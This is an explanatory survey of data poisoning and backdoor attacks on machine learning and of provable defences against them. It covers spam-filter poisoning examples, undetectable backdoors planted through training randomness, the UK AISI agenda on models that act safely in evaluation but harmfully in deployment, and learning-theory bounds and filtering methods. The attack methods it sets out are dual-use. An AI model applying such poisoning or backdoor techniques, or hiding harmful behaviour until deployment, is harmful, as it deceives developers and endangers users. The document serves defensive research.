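# Information-theoretic defences against data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning

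## Poisoning, backdoors and what an information-theoretic guarantee promises

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote, which exposes it to attacks that ordinary software does not face. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained system err in a way the attacker chooses. An attacker with access to the model itself can change its weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker with neither kind of access can still search for inputs that the model gets wrong. An information-theoretic defence against any of these attacks comes with a proof that holds however much computing power the attacker has.

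Such proofs are rare in machine learning, where developers mostly adopt protections because they seem to work. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, stated in its taxonomy of attacks that no such proofs exist for the algorithms widely used in modern AI systems. It added that researchers have begun to publish theorems showing limits on what common protections can achieve.

### How an attacker gets in

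SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, is a convenient example because its learning rule is short enough to follow by hand. A word's raw spam score is $s/(s+h)$, where $s$ and $h$ are the fractions of spam and legitimate messages in the training set that contain the word. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies the message as legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as unsure otherwise.

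In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes by sending it mail. In their scenario, an organisation periodically retrains the filter on everything it receives, so any outsider's message can become a training example. Their dictionary attack uses messages that each contain all 98,568 words of an English dictionary. The victim correctly marks these messages as spam, which raises the spam score of every ordinary word. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "quorum" occurs in one spam message and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is about 0.05. Adding 101 dictionary messages raises it to about 0.83. With that many attack messages, 1% of the training set, Nelson and colleagues found that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

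The dictionary attack is untargeted and aims to cause errors everywhere, whereas targeted poisoning aims at particular inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants the victim's spam filter to block a rival's bid, and so sends the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. They added 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets.

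A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates it. A spammer might get messages containing an odd phrase labelled as legitimate, then use the same phrase in real spam later. Nelson and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that attack mail is always labelled as spam. But even careful labelling doesn't stop every such attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" An honest person would label the harmless version as legitimate, but the two are identical to a filter that only looks at which words occur. Attacks that work without control over the labels are called clean-label poisoning.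 Language models, whose developers gather training text from the internet, are also vulnerable to poisoning.

An attacker inside the training process can compromise a model without altering its data. NIST lists control of the model's parameters and control of the source code, including the random number generator, as separate attacker capabilities. The random numbers determine, among other things, the order in which training goes through the examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that reordering natural, unaltered training data is enough to plant a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, then sells customers advice on how to slightly change the last digits of the amount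 they request so that the model approves the loan. In one of their constructions, the firm trains faithfully on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, and no efficient test can detect this under a hardness assumption.

Attacks through inputs target a model without interfering with its training. For example, a spammer misspells words that would identify a message as spam. In image recognition, the usual version is the adversarial example, a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that still change the model's answer.

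### Writing the attacker down

Nobody can check a claim that a filter is "secure against poisoning" until somebody specifies the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they argue, a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For the dictionary attack the threat model would run roughly as follows:

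- What the attacker corrupts: the training set only. The attacker writes the bodies of messages but not the headers, and every attack message carries the label "spam".
- The poisoning budget: $m = 101$ messages added to 10,000, or a fraction $\eta$ of about 1%.
- The goal: legitimate mail ends up in the spam folder.
- What the attacker knows: how SpamBayes works and which language the victim writes in, but not the victim's mail.
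- What the defender sees: the trained filter and every training message, with nothing to mark the poisoned ones.

Small changes to these lines, such as the unit used to measure the budget, can determine whether a proof covers an attack. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 dictionary messages, 2% of the total, contained about seven times as many words as the whole original training set. A proof that tolerates corruption in 2% of messages covers this attack, but one that tolerates corruption in only 2% of words does not.

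The attacker's route into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists six ways for information about a backdoor to reach a model: the labels of poisoned data, training inputs optimised with the trigger rule in mind, the randomness of training, the weights, a secret supplied when the model is in use, and an outside service the model consults. Kaneko proved that a backdoor that enters only through the labels cannot be concealed as cryptography would conceal it, because anyone with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's training procedure and recover the rule.

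The field follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a convention from cryptography, and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. White-box access means seeing a model's weights and code, while black-box access means only being able to give it inputs and read its outputs. NIST uses these terms for what the attacker knows, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the person looking for a backdoor can see.

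### Tested, proved on an assumption, proved outright

A defence for the spam filter can be tested against known attacks, but the results cover only the attacks that were run. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. A computational guarantee is a proof that the defence is secure provided the attacker cannot solve some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, so it no longer holds if the problem turns out to be easy. An information-theoretic guarantee is a proof that the defence withstands every attacker in the threat model, however much computing power they have.

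An "unlimited" attacker here is unlimited only in computing power. *Formalization of security* (2026) explains that cryptographers working in the information-theoretic setting still restrict how many queries the adversary may make, and bound the chance of a successful attack in terms of that number. In the computational setting, they restrict computing power as well. Similarly, a poisoning attacker with infinite computing power and a budget of 101 messages can still use only 101 messages, but can choose the most harmful ones possible.

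A guarantee is stronger if it allows for an unbounded attacker, but weaker if it requires an unbounded defender, because somebody has to run the defence. Suppose the owner of the spam filter knows that exactly 101 of 10,101 training messages are poisoned, and proposes to retrain the filter on every subset that leaves out 101 messages. One of those subsets is clean, but there are about $10^{244}$ of them, so a theorem that relies on trying them all describes a defence that nobody can run in practice.

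The gap appears in theorems as well as toy cases. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who must decide whether a given input is a backdoor trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, success depends almost entirely on how rich the class of models is and how much of the model's behaviour the attacker may change. If the defender has to finish in a reasonable time, defence is impossible for some very general classes of models, given certain cryptographic assumptions. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give attacker and defender separate computing limits and study how results change with the difference between those limits. Many papers are less explicit, so readers have to work out which side has unlimited computing power.

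### Three quantities behind the proofs

Total variation distance measures how well anyone could tell two situations apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose a clean filter sends 90% of legitimate mail to the inbox, 7% to "unsure" and 3% to spam, while a tampered copy sends 85%, 9% and 6%. The two differ most on the event "not the inbox", which has probability 10% for the clean filter and 15% for the tampered one, so the distance is 0.05. If a coin toss picks one of the filters and a tester sees its verdict on one random legitimate message, the tester can identify the filter correctly at most 52.5% of the time, which is one half plus half the distance. No amount of computing improves on that, which is why the measure appears in information-theoretic arguments. More data does help, but with ten independent verdicts the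 distance is at most ten times 0.05, so the tester could be right at most 75% of the time. Total variation distance belongs to a larger family of measures called f-divergences.

VC dimension measures how rich a class of models is, as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a simple class of spam filters gives each message a fixed suspicion score and marks as spam everything at or above some cut-off. Changing the cut-off can give any one message either label, but no cut-off marks the less suspicious of two messages as spam and the more suspicious one as legitimate, so the VC dimension is 1. Filters that add up a weight for each of $d$ words and compare the total with a cut-off have VC dimension $d+1$, which is 98,569 for the dictionary in the attack on SpamBayes.

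PAC learning ties this richness to the amount of data that training needs. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct", and *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) spells them out: with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned model has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. Take the cut-off filter again, and suppose that some true cut-off separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. The learner sets its own cut-off at the lowest score among the spam messages in its sample. It can then err only on spam that falls between the true cut-off and its own. For that band to hold more than 5% of all mail, every message in the sample must have missed it, and with 90 messages the chance of this is at most $0.95^{90}$, or just under 1%. So 90 random messages suffice for 5% error with 99% confidence. For a class of VC dimension $d$, Kaneko gives the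 standard bound

$$m = O\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For the word-weight filter the term $d/\varepsilon$ alone is about two million messages at 5% error, leaving constants aside.

All of this assumes that the sample comes at random from the same mail that the filter will later classify. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker can easily break it. Even with the 90 honest messages still in the sample, one planted message with a suspicion score of zero and the label "spam" lowers the learned cut-off to zero, so the filter marks everything as spam. A theory of learning under poisoning has to establish which guarantees still hold when the assumption fails by a known amount.

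### Why testing has not been enough

The case for proofs rests largely on the poor record of defences supported only by tests. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a recording of one such defence failing. The defence, published that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, was meant to protect an image classifier against adversarial examples. The classifier got 92% of ordinary test images right. When Carlini ran the defence's own published attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tried. The attack adjusts each image in the direction that should increase the model's error, so the rise suggested that the direction was wrong. Carlini reversed it by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

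Carlini conceded that one bad paper proves little, then turned to the best work. Researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. Progress on the standard benchmark had looked roughly linear up to 2020, then levelled off over the next four years. Researchers also knew how to test defences in this setting better than in any other. Carlini said that two days were enough to find out whether an image defence works, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model defence.

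Other counts give similar results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three studies in which attackers adapted their methods to the defence. They evaded ten proposed detection methods in the first, got around seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in the second, and broke all thirteen defences examined in the third. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences for language models, fully or substantially. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs, remains robust in tests, but it scales poorly and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor defences seem to be poorly tested. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate them, found that only a small fraction are tested against recent attacks.

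Running a large number of random tests does not fix this. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, while an attacker deliberately searches for that rare failure.

Proofs should end the cycle of attacks and defences, and *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that they do, at least for certificates. A certificate is a computed proof that one prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) are much more sceptical. They point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and that an input an attacker has already altered can receive one too. They worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other precautions. Both positions seem right within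 their limits. The proof does settle what it covers, and the dispute is about how much that is.

### What a useful guarantee must show

A theorem can be perfectly correct and protect nobody. To be worth relying on, a guarantee has to meet at least six conditions.

1. The threat model has to resemble attackers who exist. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates for images, which limit the size of the change to the pixels, are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture.
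2. The proof has to cover every attack in the threat model. A theorem about dictionary attacks says nothing about a contractor trying to block one rival's bid.
3. The bound has to beat guessing. A proof that a spam filter errs on at most 60% of messages is worse than tossing a coin. This is a live problem for large models, since many bounds get weaker as VC dimension grows, and Kaneko describes the general sample bound as loose at the scale of current language models.
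4. The loss of ordinary accuracy has to be tolerable. A filter that lets every message through is immune to poisoning and useless. In a milder case, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that a leading certified method for images got 84% of ordinary pictures right when the best unprotected model got 91%.
5. Somebody has to be able to compute the defence. This excludes searches through $10^{244}$ subsets, and also some methods that look harmless on paper. Cullen and colleagues observe that one family of certificates needs so much time and memory that it limits the size of model anyone can certify.
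6. The defender has to be able to check the assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to neutralise some backdoors by adding random noise to each input, but the method needs a known limit on how far the trigger changes the input. An attacker who learns the limit can build a trigger that exceeds it.

The accuracy condition is why researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a stated budget. A filter that lets every message through would have a certificate for all of them, but only the legitimate ones would count towards its certified accuracy.

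### The Alignment Project's questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made backdoors part of its Alignment Project, a research programme that began in July 2025 and is also funded by other governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and total funding reached £27 million across all subjects. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

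The relevant part of the agenda is AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*. Its concern is a model that behaves well throughout training and evaluation and then does harm under conditions that arise only once it is in use. Detecting such a backdoor before the trigger appears may be impossible, so the agenda asks about mitigation as well, which can mean making a model's answers safe without first deciding whether anyone has tampered with it. It poses six questions:

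- Can researchers improve on the existing formal definitions of what it means to be defendable against backdoors?
- When is defence possible?
- Does further training remove backdoors?
- What other methods could work?
- Is there a natural class of models that a defender can protect efficiently but that no one can efficiently PAC-learn?
- Is there a more general way to insert undetectable backdoors, one that needs less special structure in the network?

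The first four questions are broad enough to describe most of the field. The question about a natural class is much narrower. Christiano and colleagues had already proved that efficient learning implies efficient defence and that the converse fails, so the remaining task is to find a counterexample to the converse that might arise outside a proof. The question about insertion concerns the attacker's methods. One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues needs a network that uses the cosine function, because the hidden pattern must repeat at regular intervals. Few practical networks are built around cosines, so a method without that requirement would make the threat more relevant to the models people use.

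## Theorems on the error that poisoned training data can force

Some poisoning attacks succeed against every possible learner, where a learner is any procedure that turns a training set into a model. Theorems about these attacks limit what any defence can achieve with only the poisoned data, however much computing power the defender has. The severity of the limit depends mostly on whether the attacker wants errors in general or an error on one particular input.

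### Two truths, one training set

Malicious noise is the oldest formal model of poisoning, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1985. Each training example has an independent probability $\eta$ of falling into the attacker's hands, and the attacker can replace it with anything. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that, for almost any class of models, no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ unless

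$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 90% accuracy, the attacker must control less than one example in eleven, or about 9%.

The proof uses two possible worlds and an attacker who makes their training data look the same. For example, a mailbox might receive scams, which are always spam, personal letters, which never are, and newsletters and invoices. In world A, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, while in world B it's the other way round. The learner receives its examples of spam and of legitimate mail separately. If spam in world A is 90% scams and 10% newsletters, and the attacker replaces one spam example in eleven with an invoice, the learner sees 9/11 scams, 1/11 newsletters and 1/11 invoices. In world B, spam is 90% scams and 10% invoices, and the attacker replaces one example in eleven with a newsletter, which produces the same mixture. The attacker treats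 the legitimate mail in the same way. The total variation distance between the two poisoned datasets is then zero, so the learner can only guess which world it is in. A filter that is right in one world misclassifies 10% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail in the other.

Learners can get close to this limit. Choosing the model with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data gives an error of about $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is the best possible for models that give each input a fixed answer. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) halved this to $\eta/(2(1-\eta))$ by using models that answer some inputs at random. In the mailbox example, a filter that tosses a coin for every newsletter and invoice gets 5% of the spam wrong in both worlds, instead of 10% in one of them.

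Blanc also studied nasty noise, where the attacker sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. The lowest possible error is then $2\eta$ if the learner's answers are fixed and $1.5\eta$ if they are random. It falls to $\eta$ if the learner also knows the distribution of honest inputs.

None of these limits depends on how rich the class of models is. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that a learner with unlimited computing power can reach an error of order $\eta$ for any class with a finite VC dimension. A larger VC dimension requires more examples, but an attacker who controls 0.1% of them still causes an average error of only about 0.1%.

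### An attacker who knows the target

A low average error is little comfort to somebody the attacker has singled out. The contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder doesn't care about the rest of the mail, and can spend the whole poisoning budget on one message. Instance-targeted poisoning is a model of this kind of attacker:

1. A training set of $n$ examples and one further example, the target, come independently from the same distribution.
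2. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's true label, and replaces up to $\eta n$ of the training examples.
3. The learner trains on the result without knowing the target.
4. The attacker wins if the model gets the target wrong.

The error rate here is the attacker's chance of winning, averaged over training sets and targets. Since the target is random, an error rate of 1% means roughly that the attacker can win against one input in a hundred. The rival's bid might be one of those, so a 1% error rate doesn't mean that any particular input is 99% safe.

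In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) solved the case where some model in the class labels all honest data correctly. The best achievable error is then of order $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. So an attacker who knows the target can force roughly $d$ times as much error as one who doesn't.

The lower bound relies on inputs that are rare enough for the attacker to overwhelm. Consider a spam filter that uses only the sender's identity, with ten possible senders, and can classify each as a spammer or not, so $d = 10$. One sender accounts for 99.55% of the mail and the other nine for 0.05% each. In a training set of 100,000 messages, each rare sender has about 50, while a budget of $\eta = 0.1\%$ lets the attacker alter 100. If the target comes from a rare sender, the attacker can relabel every training message from that sender.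 Suppose each sender's status is an independent coin toss, so the other senders' messages provide no information about it. A learner that follows the altered labels always misclassifies the target, and one that ignores them is wrong half the time. Rare senders make up 0.45% of the mail, so every learner gets at least about 0.22% of targets wrong. Without the attacker, one message from each sender would be enough to classify every target correctly. Each additional rare sender adds the same amount of error, which gives the bound its factor of $d$.

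To prove the upper bound, Hanneke and colleagues divide the training set into about $7\eta n$ groups, train a model on each, and take a majority vote. With 100,000 messages and $\eta = 0.1\%$, there are 700 groups of about 143 messages. The attacker's 100 changes can affect at most 100 groups, or one in seven. If fewer than a sixth of the models would misclassify the target without the attack, fewer than a third misclassify it after the attack, so the majority vote is still correct.

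The last step is to bound the chance that a sixth or more of the models are wrong on honest data. A good learner trained on a group of this size has an error of at most $7d\eta$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least a sixth of the models are wrong at once is at most six times that, or $42d\eta$. Larger groups would produce better models but fewer votes, making the majority easier to overturn. The procedure is deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing exactly how it works. Some of the certificates covered later also use votes of this kind.

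### When no model is perfect

When two people disagree about whether the same newsletter is spam, no filter can be right about every message. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting. They measure a learner by its excess error, which is how much its error on honest data exceeds that of the best model in the class.

Deterministic learners, which always produce the same model from the same data, fail badly here. Hanneke and colleagues showed this with a coin-tossing example. The learner sees $n$ tosses and must predict the next one, whose outcome the attacker already knows. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. In 20 million tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 10 million by about 2,200, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1% can change 20,000 tosses. The attacker can therefore almost always make the wrong side the majority,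 which raises the error from 50% to nearly 100%.

Other deterministic rules do no better. If a deterministic rule predicts tails after seeing only tails and heads after seeing only heads, there is some bias of the coin at which it predicts heads exactly half the time. At that bias, changing on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ tosses is almost always enough to flip the prediction. That share of the data shrinks as $n$ grows, so extra data makes a deterministic learner easier to attack.

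A randomised learner can shift its prediction gradually instead of flipping it all at once. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that this is enough to make learning possible when no perfect model exists, though with a larger error than when one does. The best achievable excess error is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors.

#### The poisoned coin

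The proof that no learner can do better also starts with a coin. Let $F(p)$ be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing honest tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For $\eta = 0.1\%$, $\sqrt\eta$ is about 3.2%, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A good learner must almost always predict tails at $p = 46.8\%$ and heads at $p = 53.2\%$. Otherwise its excess error would be of order $\sqrt\eta$ even without an attacker, and there would be nothing left to prove.
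2. $F$ therefore climbs from near 0 to near 1 over a range of 6.3 percentage points.
3. The attacker can make the coin look as if its bias were up to 0.1 points higher or lower. For example, turning each tail of a fair coin into a head with probability 0.2% produces exactly the data that an honest coin with $p = 50.1\%$ would.
4. The range contains about 32 steps of 0.2 points, so on at least one of them $F$ rises by about 3 points or more.
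5. The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that step. If the target is heads, the attacker makes the coin look less likely to land heads, and if it is tails, more likely. This adds about half of the rise in $F$ to the error, or 1.6 points.

This is Kearns and Li's argument with a chain of 32 neighbouring truths instead of two. A flatter $F$ would make each step safer but make the learner wrong more often on honest data.

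With $d$ coins, each coin has about $n/d$ of the tosses. The attacker uses the whole budget on the target's coin and so corrupts a fraction $d\eta$ of its tosses, which turns $\sqrt\eta$ into $\sqrt{d\eta}$. To prevent a learner from inferring one coin's bias from the others, Chornomaz and colleagues draw each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

The rate is worse than $d\eta$ because the attacker no longer has to outweigh all the honest evidence about the target, which is feasible only when the target is a rare input. When honest labels are almost evenly split, a small proportion of poisoned examples is enough to change the prediction, so common inputs are vulnerable too.

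#### Choosing models by exponential weights

For a single coin, a simple learner achieves the $\sqrt\eta$ rate. It picks about $1/\eta$ tosses at random and predicts the majority side. With $\eta = 0.1\%$, that means 1,000 tosses, of which about one is poisoned. A fair coin splits 1,000 tosses exactly evenly only 2.5% of the time, so one changed toss rarely matters.

Subsampling doesn't work as well for richer classes, because a few changed examples can completely alter what an ordinary learning method produces. Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose a model at random in a way that favours accurate ones. For a class of $N$ models, the learner picks model $h$ with probability proportional to

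$$e^{-tL(h)}, \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\eta}},$$

where $L(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong. Suppose there are two filters, one with 10% training error and one with 15%. At $\eta = 0.1\%$, $t$ is about 26, and the learner picks the better filter 79% of the time. By altering 0.1% of the examples, the attacker can narrow the gap between the two error rates from 5 points to 4.8 at most, which reduces the 79% to 78%.

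A larger $t$ would favour the better filter more strongly but make the choice more sensitive to poisoning. The formula for $t$ balances the error from favouring the better filter too weakly against the error from poisoning, so that each is of order $\sqrt{\eta\log N}$. The same rule appears in differential privacy, the subject of a later section.

#### Private and public randomness

Everything so far assumes private randomness, meaning the attacker doesn't see the learner's random bits. With public randomness, the attacker sees them before choosing the poison. This seems to remove the benefit of randomness, since a learner with known random bits is deterministic. If the choice of filter depended arbitrarily on the bits and the data, the attacker could try small changes to the data until the learner chose the wrong filter.

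Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by having the learner draw a single number $r$ between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the better filter marks the target as spam and the worse one doesn't. On honest data the probability of "spam" is 79%, so the learner answers "spam" if $r$ is at most 0.79. The attacker can lower this threshold only to 0.78, so the attack works only if $r$ falls between 0.78 and 0.79. An attacker who sees $r$ knows whether the attack will work, but can't make it work more often.

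The result about deterministic learners doesn't apply here, because it needs a coin whose bias is exactly at the learner's tipping point. This learner's tipping point depends on $r$, and the coin's bias is fixed before the learner draws $r$. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the same technique turns any learner with a guarantee under private randomness into one with the same guarantee under public randomness. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can change the underlying distribution after seeing $r$.

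### What the bounds say for $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1\%$

Here $d\eta$ is 1% and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 10%, but both rates leave out constant factors. The papers give explicit constants, which lead to the following figures:

| Setting | Rate | Error that no learner can avoid in the worst case | Error that some learner guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise, random answers allowed | $\eta/(2(1-\eta))$ | 0.05% | 0.05%, given enough data |
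| Known target, perfect model exists | $d\eta$ | 0.03% | 42% |
| Known target, no perfect model (excess error) | $\sqrt{d\eta}$ | 0.28% | none, as the formula exceeds 100% |

With a perfect model, the lower and upper bounds are $d\eta/32$ and $42d\eta$, more than a thousandfold apart. The ten-sender mailbox raises the lower bound to 0.22%, which narrows the gap slightly. The optimal error might therefore be negligible or barely better than guessing. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and they list closing the gap as an open problem.

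Without a perfect model, the lower bound is $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$ and the upper bound is $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/(d\eta))$. For $d = 10$, the upper bound is below 50% only if the attacker controls fewer than about one example in 12 million.

The theorems establish how the error grows with $d$ and $\eta$, but not how large it is for a given system. They are even less informative for richer classes. For the word-weight spam filter, whose VC dimension is 98,569, the upper bounds are useless at $\eta = 0.1\%$, and the lower bound for the perfect-model case never rises above 1%. The section on language models covers what these rates could mean at much larger scales.

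### More data and more computing

Collecting more data doesn't help while $\eta$ stays fixed, because the attacker's budget grows with the training set. The lower bounds of Kearns and Li and of Hanneke and colleagues hold however large the sample is. Chornomaz and colleagues proved a stronger result for the agnostic setting, that every learner has a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many sample sizes. This follows because their hard distributions form a finite set that doesn't depend on the sample size, so at least one of them must be hard for the learner infinitely often as $n$ grows.

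If the attacker can plant only a fixed number of examples, however, the poisoned fraction $\eta$ shrinks as the training set grows. The 101 dictionary messages that crippled SpamBayes made up 1% of its training set, but among a million honest messages they would be only 0.01%. Chornomaz and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that any PAC-learnable class remains learnable under targeted poisoning if $\eta$ shrinks to zero as the data grow.

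The general learners that achieve the optimal rates aren't practical. Taking a vote takes little computation, but Hanneke and colleagues train each voter with the one-inclusion graph algorithm. A direct implementation considers every way that the class can label a group's examples together with the target, which can approach $10^{15}$ ways for 143 examples and $d = 10$. Linear classifiers are an exception when a perfect one exists. In that case, support vector machines, a standard and fast training method, satisfy the same error bound as the one-inclusion graph algorithm, so a vote among them also achieves the $d\eta$ rate.

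Exponential weights are harder to make practical. To handle an infinite class, the learner first draws a small random subsample, which contains 50 examples for $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1\%$ and has at most a 5% chance of including a poisoned one. It keeps one model for each way the class can label those 50 examples, which could mean 13 billion models, and scores each of them on the other half of the training set.

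Researchers have made more progress on efficiency for untargeted attacks. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal error $\eta$ under nasty noise, for a known distribution of inputs. The algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds the model with the fewest training mistakes, which is NP-hard in the worst case for linear classifiers. The paper also gives algorithms that don't need the subroutine. For a linear classifier on Gaussian inputs, their running time is the number of input features raised to a power of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$, that power is around 100.

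## Finding and removing corrupted training examples: proofs and tests on datasets

One defence against poisoning is to clean the training set before using it. The dictionary messages in the attack on SpamBayes would be easy to spot, since ordinary mail doesn't contain 98,568 different words, but a careful attacker can make each poisoned example look normal on its own. Filtering can still remove many poisoned examples when clean data has a regular structure that an attack has to disturb, though it is subject to the limits in the previous section, which apply to every learner.

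### Estimating a mean from poisoned data

The clearest proofs come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. They mostly concern estimating the mean of a set of points, which is a simpler task than training a classifier. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the standard attacker, who inspects all the samples and then replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of them with arbitrary points. This attacker can move the ordinary mean anywhere by placing a single point far enough away. Discarding far-away points helps, but it isn't enough when the points have many coordinates.

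Suppose a defender receives four million points with 400 coordinates each, and 1% of them come from an attacker. The clean points follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around an unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical clean point lies about 20 units from the mean, because its 400 deviations combine to $\sqrt{400}$. If the attacker places all 40,000 poisoned points 20 units from the mean in the same direction, they are no farther out than typical clean points, but they shift the average of the data by 0.2. Taking the median of each coordinate instead can be worse, with an error of 0.25 if the poison raises every coordinate equally.

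Spectral filtering catches this attack by looking at variance:

1. Find the direction in which the data varies most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software computes quickly.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean. Here it is 4.95 instead of 1, and the direction points towards the poison.
3. Otherwise, remove the points that lie farthest out in that direction. Only about two clean points are more than 5 units out and the poison is at 20, so a cut-off of 10 removes all the poison and nothing else.
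4. Repeat with the remaining points. The variance is now about 1 in every direction, so the filter stops.

The method works because an attacker can't move the mean far without adding variance. To move it by $\delta$, the poisoned points must lie $\delta/\eta$ away on average, which adds about $\delta^2/\eta$ to the variance in that direction. Poisoned points scattered in random directions may escape the filter, but their effects mostly cancel out.

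A more careful attacker might place the points only 3 units out, which moves the mean by 0.03 and raises the variance by 8%. Removing everything beyond 2.9 units then discards the 40,000 poisoned points and about 15,000 clean ones. This is acceptable, since Diakonikolas and Kane's analysis requires only two thirds of the removed points to be poisoned. If the attacker places the points 2 units out, a similar cut-off would discard about 227,000 clean points, so the filter has to leave the poison in, but the poison moves the mean by only 0.02.

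Some error is unavoidable, by the same argument from two possible worlds that Kearns and Li used. Even an attacker who can only add points, and who contributes 1% of the data, can make the data follow the same distribution whether the true mean is 0 or 0.025. Every estimator is therefore off by at least 0.0125 in one of the two cases, however large the dataset.

### What the proofs assume about clean data

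The filter works only if we know how much clean data should vary. Diakonikolas and Kane require the clean points to be stable, meaning that removing any small fraction of them barely changes the mean or the variance in any direction. A Gaussian sample satisfies this once it has on the order of $d/\eta^2$ points, where $d$ is now the number of coordinates. In the example, that is four million points, ignoring constants.

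Without any assumption about the distribution, estimating its mean from corrupted samples can be impossible. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which the mean is the only value that occurs more than once. The mean is easy to find in clean data, but an attacker can erase all information about it by replacing every copy.

Weaker assumptions lead to larger errors. The best possible error is of order $\eta$ for Gaussian data, but of order $\sqrt\eta$ if the defender knows only an upper limit on the variance. At $\eta = 1\%$, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1 standard deviations, again ignoring constants. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) showed that filtering achieves the $\sqrt\eta$ rate.

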